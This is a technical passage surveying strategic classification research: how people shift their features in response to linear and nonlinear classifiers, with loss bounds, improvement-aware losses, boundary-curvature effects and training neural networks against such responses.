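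For example, let r = 0.2 and b = 0, and suppose the weights could be (5, 0) or (3, 4), with (5, 0) the true ones. A person at (-0.19, -0.1) is 0.19 from the first boundary and 0.194 from the second, but 0.215 from the nearest point that both classifiers accept. That distance exceeds r, so they do not move, and the true classifier rejects them. If their label is +1, the decision is wrong, but the approximate shift of 1 gives a loss of 1 - (-0.95 + 1) = 0.95, which is below the classification error of 1. The exact shift is 0.866, which gives a loss of 1.08.

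So the approximate loss is not an upper bound for positive people in the corners. It remains one for negative people, because overstating their shift only raises their loss. For two features and weights of equal length, the paper proves that the approximation changes the loss by at most

k(1 - cos β),

where β is the angle between the direction of -w and the line from the corner to the crossing point. In the example β is 30°, and the difference is exactly this limit, 0.134. One can restore a valid bound by adding the largest such difference, multiplied by the share of the population that is positive and in the corners.

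In the paper's experiments with Gaussian data, the approximation was inexact for 45% of points on average, and for those points the typical discrepancy was 13% of the average true loss. But the bound fails only for people with positive labels who lie between the rounded and pointed boundaries, and the paper does not count them. Training also replaces the maxima and minima in the formula with smooth averages, which moves the training loss a little further from a guaranteed bound.

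As with a public classifier, a direct test on fresh cases is safer, and it is practical because finding one person's best move is a convex problem. It remains practical even if the bank reveals only a range for each weight. With d features, those ranges give 2^d extreme combinations of weights, but the solver can add them one at a time, choosing the most demanding at each step. In the experiments, it rarely needed more than about d of them.

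Ambiguity about which classifier is in use can also make a linear classifier more accurate. On the artificial data where the strategic hinge loss raised accuracy from 62.9% to 88.4%, publishing two possible classifiers raised it to 94.5%, and publishing three raised it to 99.2%. The positive cases fill a half-plane and an adjoining region with corners. No straight boundary fits this shape, but one true classifier and two decoys can produce it. The data suit the method by design, so the gain illustrates what ambiguity can do but doesn't estimate its usual benefit.

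A more realistic test used US census data to predict who has a job, though the responses were again simulated. Accuracy rose as the rules permitted wider ranges for the weights, then levelled off before the learner had used all the ambiguity it was allowed. Training a strategic classifier first and widening the ranges afterwards worked badly, and accuracy soon fell to 50%. When the rules allowed very little ambiguity, the joint method was no better than this simpler one.

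### When moving changes the label

A course that raises an applicant's test score may also make them a better student. Shrivastava and colleagues model this by letting the probability of a positive label, η, depend on the features after they change, so someone who moves from x to x′ has a positive label with probability η(x′) instead of η(x). They assume that η never decreases as any feature rises and that it depends on the features only through a weighted sum.

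Suppose a single feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with η(x) = x, and people can raise it by up to 0.2. If moving doesn't change labels, the best threshold is 0.7, and the error is 25%, the same as if nobody could move. If moving improves outcomes, the error at this threshold falls to 23%, because everyone who moves reaches 0.7 and has a 70% chance of success. In this second case, a threshold of 0.5, which is best when nobody moves, has an error of 27%.

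Shrivastava and colleagues prove that this ordering always holds under their assumptions. When people can improve, the best classifier for fixed labels is never worse than the best classifier for people who do not move. They recommend the fixed-label classifier when nobody can estimate η reliably. With one feature and a strictly increasing η, the best threshold for people who can improve lies between the other two thresholds or equals one of them.

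The shift k does not change in this model, because people still move whenever a yes is worth the cost. What changes is the label in the loss. Let q be the probability that the outcome after the response is positive, given the original label. For a person with label +1, q = 1. For a person with label -1,

q = (η(x′) - η(x))/(1 - η(x)),

which is zero if they do not move. The weighted hinge loss is

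q max{0, 1 - (f(x) + k)} + (1 - q) max{0, 1 + f(x) + k}.

Suppose an applicant has label -1 and a score of -0.5, and k = 1. If moving raises the probability of repayment from 40% to 70%, then q = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The weighted loss is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, compared with a strategic hinge loss of 1.5. The loss is lower because accepting this applicant now has a 50% chance of being correct.

If η is known, the average weighted loss is an upper bound on the error, since each of the two hinge terms is at least 1 whenever the decision is wrong for its label. In practice the learner has to estimate η from people who have not yet moved. Let ε be the largest error in the estimate at any input that people could present, and let C be the largest size that the shifted score f(x) + k can have. With probability at least 1 - δ, the error is at most the average weighted loss on n training cases plus

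c(1 + C)√(D/n) + (1 + C)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) + 4Cε.

Here c is an unspecified constant, and D is less than 12(d + 1) for d features. The first two terms shrink as the training set grows, but the last does not, because it depends on a separate sample used to estimate η.

The factor of 4 is the product of two factors of 2. Errors of ε at x and x′ can change the expected weight q by at most 2ε, and the loss changes by at most 2C times the change in q. With C = 5, an estimate that is off by 2 percentage points adds 0.4 to the bound.

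The same steps allow a much smaller last term, 4kε times the share of people who move. People who do not move have q equal to 0 or 1 whatever the estimate of η, so only those who move contribute, and their shifted scores lie between 0 and k. With k = 1 and 20% of people moving, the 2-point error adds 0.016.

A more serious difficulty is the assumption that η describes what happens when people change their features. A correlation in the original data does not establish this. In Hardt and colleagues' example of books at home, the model would treat each unread book in the attic as a real improvement in the pupil's prospects. The upper bound can then fail. If a negative person moves and their outcome does not improve, accepting them is certainly wrong, but for shifted scores up to 1 their weighted loss is

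1 + (f(x) + k)(1 - 2q),

which is below 1 whenever q is above 1/2 and the shifted score is positive. The ordinary strategic hinge loss gives the person no credit for improvement and stays at 1 or more.

Shrivastava and colleagues compared three linear classifiers on four real data sets and one synthetic one. The table shows how often each classifier was wrong after people had moved and possibly improved.

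| Data | Ordinary hinge loss | Strategic hinge loss | Weighted hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 62.4% | 15.5% | 15.8% |
| HELOC (credit) | 38.9% | 32.5% | 22.0% |
| Law School | 5.3% | 30.1% | 4.7% |
| ACS Income | 40.6% | 19.5% | 6.4% |
| Synthetic | 36.6% | 21.1% | 6.3% |

On ACS Income, the weighted loss did well by encouraging improvement. It led 2,640 people to move, and 2,310 of them went from a negative to a positive outcome. With the strategic hinge loss, 794 moved and 725 improved.

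The results for Adult and Law School are harder to interpret. On these two data sets, the ordinary and strategic classifiers were trained with extra weight on the rarer label, which can raise the overall error, while the weighted-loss classifier was not. This may explain why the strategic hinge loss did so badly on Law School. The theorem suggests that it should do at least as well as the ordinary loss there, but the theorem compares the best possible classifiers rather than the ones that training finds.

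The real data sets do not record what happens to people after they respond to a classifier, so the researchers had to simulate those outcomes. The experiments therefore support the weighted loss where features cause outcomes, but they do not show how often features do.

### Curved boundaries

With a curved boundary, a budget of r can be worth different amounts of score in different places. Consider a classifier that accepts people inside an ellipse, with the score

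f(x) = 1 - x₁² - 4x₂²,

and let people move up to 0.2 in Euclidean distance. Someone at (1.3, 0) and someone at (0, 0.65) both have a score of -0.69. The first is 0.3 from the ellipse and stays put. The second is 0.15 away and moves to get a yes. No rule that looks only at the score can predict both decisions.

No single shift gives an upper bound here either. Along the short axis, people with scores as low as -0.96 can get in, so the bound for negative cases requires a shift of at least 0.96. Along the long axis, people with scores just below -0.44 cannot get in, so the bound for positive cases requires a shift of at most 0.44.

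An input-dependent correction does work. Let U(x) be the highest score within distance r of x. Apart from ties, a person ends up with a yes exactly when U(x) is zero or more, so

max{0, 1 - y U(x)}

is at least 1 for every wrong decision, whatever the shape of the boundary. For a linear classifier U(x) = f(x) + k, and this is the strategic hinge loss.

For a neural network, U(x) is as hard to compute as an adversary's worst move, but the bound stays valid if U(x) is replaced by a value no higher than it for positive cases and no lower than it for negative cases. A search for a good move gives the first kind of value, and a certified limit, such as one from interval bound propagation, gives the second. A guarantee against an adversary needs only certified limits, whereas a strategic guarantee can also use the search, because a qualified person who finds a successful move corrects the classifier's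 mistake.

### What movement does to the shape of a boundary

Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld study how responses reshape a nonlinear classifier when people lose utility in proportion to the Euclidean distance they move. If people will move up to a distance r to be accepted, everyone within r of the original accepted region ends up accepted. An accepted disk of radius 1 therefore grows to radius 1 + r, and a rejected disk of radius 1 shrinks to radius 1 - r.

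They describe the general case with the signed curvature κ, which for a circle is 1 divided by the radius. It is positive where the accepted region bulges outwards and negative where the rejected region does. At a typical boundary point, movement changes the curvature to

κ/(1 + rκ).

A straight boundary has κ = 0 and stays straight. Outward bulges of the accepted region become gentler, and their curvature cannot exceed 1/r. Bulges of the rejected region become sharper, and any part of the boundary with a curvature below -1/r disappears. With r = 0.2, a rejected disk of radius 0.5 shrinks to radius 0.3, and one of radius 0.15 vanishes because everyone inside it can move out.

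Whatever the classifier, the region accepted after people respond therefore cannot fit inside a ball of radius r, be a strip narrower than 2r, or have a sharp outward corner. Neural networks and Gaussian kernels are called universal approximators because, with enough capacity, they can approximate practically any function as closely as desired. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld conclude that no class of classifiers is universal in this sense once people can move.

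This can raise the lowest achievable error. Suppose three equally large groups sit at -0.1, 0 and 0.1 on a line, only the middle group is positive, and r = 0.2. If nobody moves, a nonlinear classifier can get everyone right. If people can move, a classifier that accepts anyone ends up accepting everyone in an interval at least 0.4 long. If that interval contains 0, it also contains at least one of the negative groups, so the error is at least 1/3, no better than rejecting everybody. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld build populations of this kind in any number of dimensions. In another construction, the best accuracy falls from 100% towards 50% as the budget grows.

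Linear classifiers do not have this problem, since lowering the constant by k recovers the original decisions. Nonlinear classifiers can still be the better choice. In simulations with two Gaussian groups, Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld computed the highest strategic accuracy that any classifier could reach on the sample. This maximum fell as the groups overlapped more and as people could move farther, but with heavily overlapping groups it stayed well above the best linear accuracy. It comes from fitting the sample as closely as movement allows, so a trained classifier would be less accurate on new people.

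Movement also affects how much data a learner needs. For example, classifiers that reject some finite set of points and accept everything else can fit any pattern of labels on a sample, so no amount of data is enough to learn reliably within this class. If people can move at all, everyone steps off the rejected points, and all these classifiers accept everyone. This case is extreme, and for many common classes, including most neural networks, movement leaves the effective complexity unchanged or raises it.

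### Training neural networks against responses

Training a network on simulated responses requires approximating them, and a poor approximation misses many of the people who could move. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) compares two ways to search for these responses. The older search raises the score minus the cost of moving, which can take people too far past the boundary or not far enough. The new one looks for the lowest-cost move that reaches the boundary. Both discard any move that fails or costs more than a positive decision is worth, so they keep only moves that would be worthwhile for a real applicant.

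Both searches were run against networks trained on nine data sets without accounting for movement. The older search found successful moves for 0% to 17% of people, depending on the data set, and the new one for 5% to 29%. The new search found more on eight of the nine, including one where it found moves for 29% of people and the older search found none. These figures are lower limits, because the new search can miss people too. When a search misses people, the measured accuracy can be too high if they are unqualified and too low if they are qualified.

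Geary and colleagues then train networks on the loss at the moved inputs, using a gradient that also accounts for how each response changes with the weights. This method had or tied for the highest strategic accuracy on seven of the nine data sets. Its gains over a network that ignored movement were mostly between 1 and 5 percentage points. On one data set it reached 64%, while a version whose gradient left out the change in responses reached 86%.

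It is unclear why the fuller gradient helps. The exact gradient is zero for people who stop exactly at the boundary, as it is for the naive hinge loss with a linear classifier. The improvement may come from imperfections in the simulated responses, or from removing a misleading part of the gradient.

How much accuracy training can recover also depends on how many people can move. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2025) reports an earlier experiment on credit data in which at least 61% of people could change an ordinary network's decision. Its accuracy fell from 73.6% to 50.0% once they responded, and training with the new search raised this only to 54.3%. In the 2026 experiment, which used the same data source, the new search found successful moves for 21% of people. After they moved, accuracy was 61.2% for the ordinary network and 64.2% for the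 network trained with the fuller gradient.
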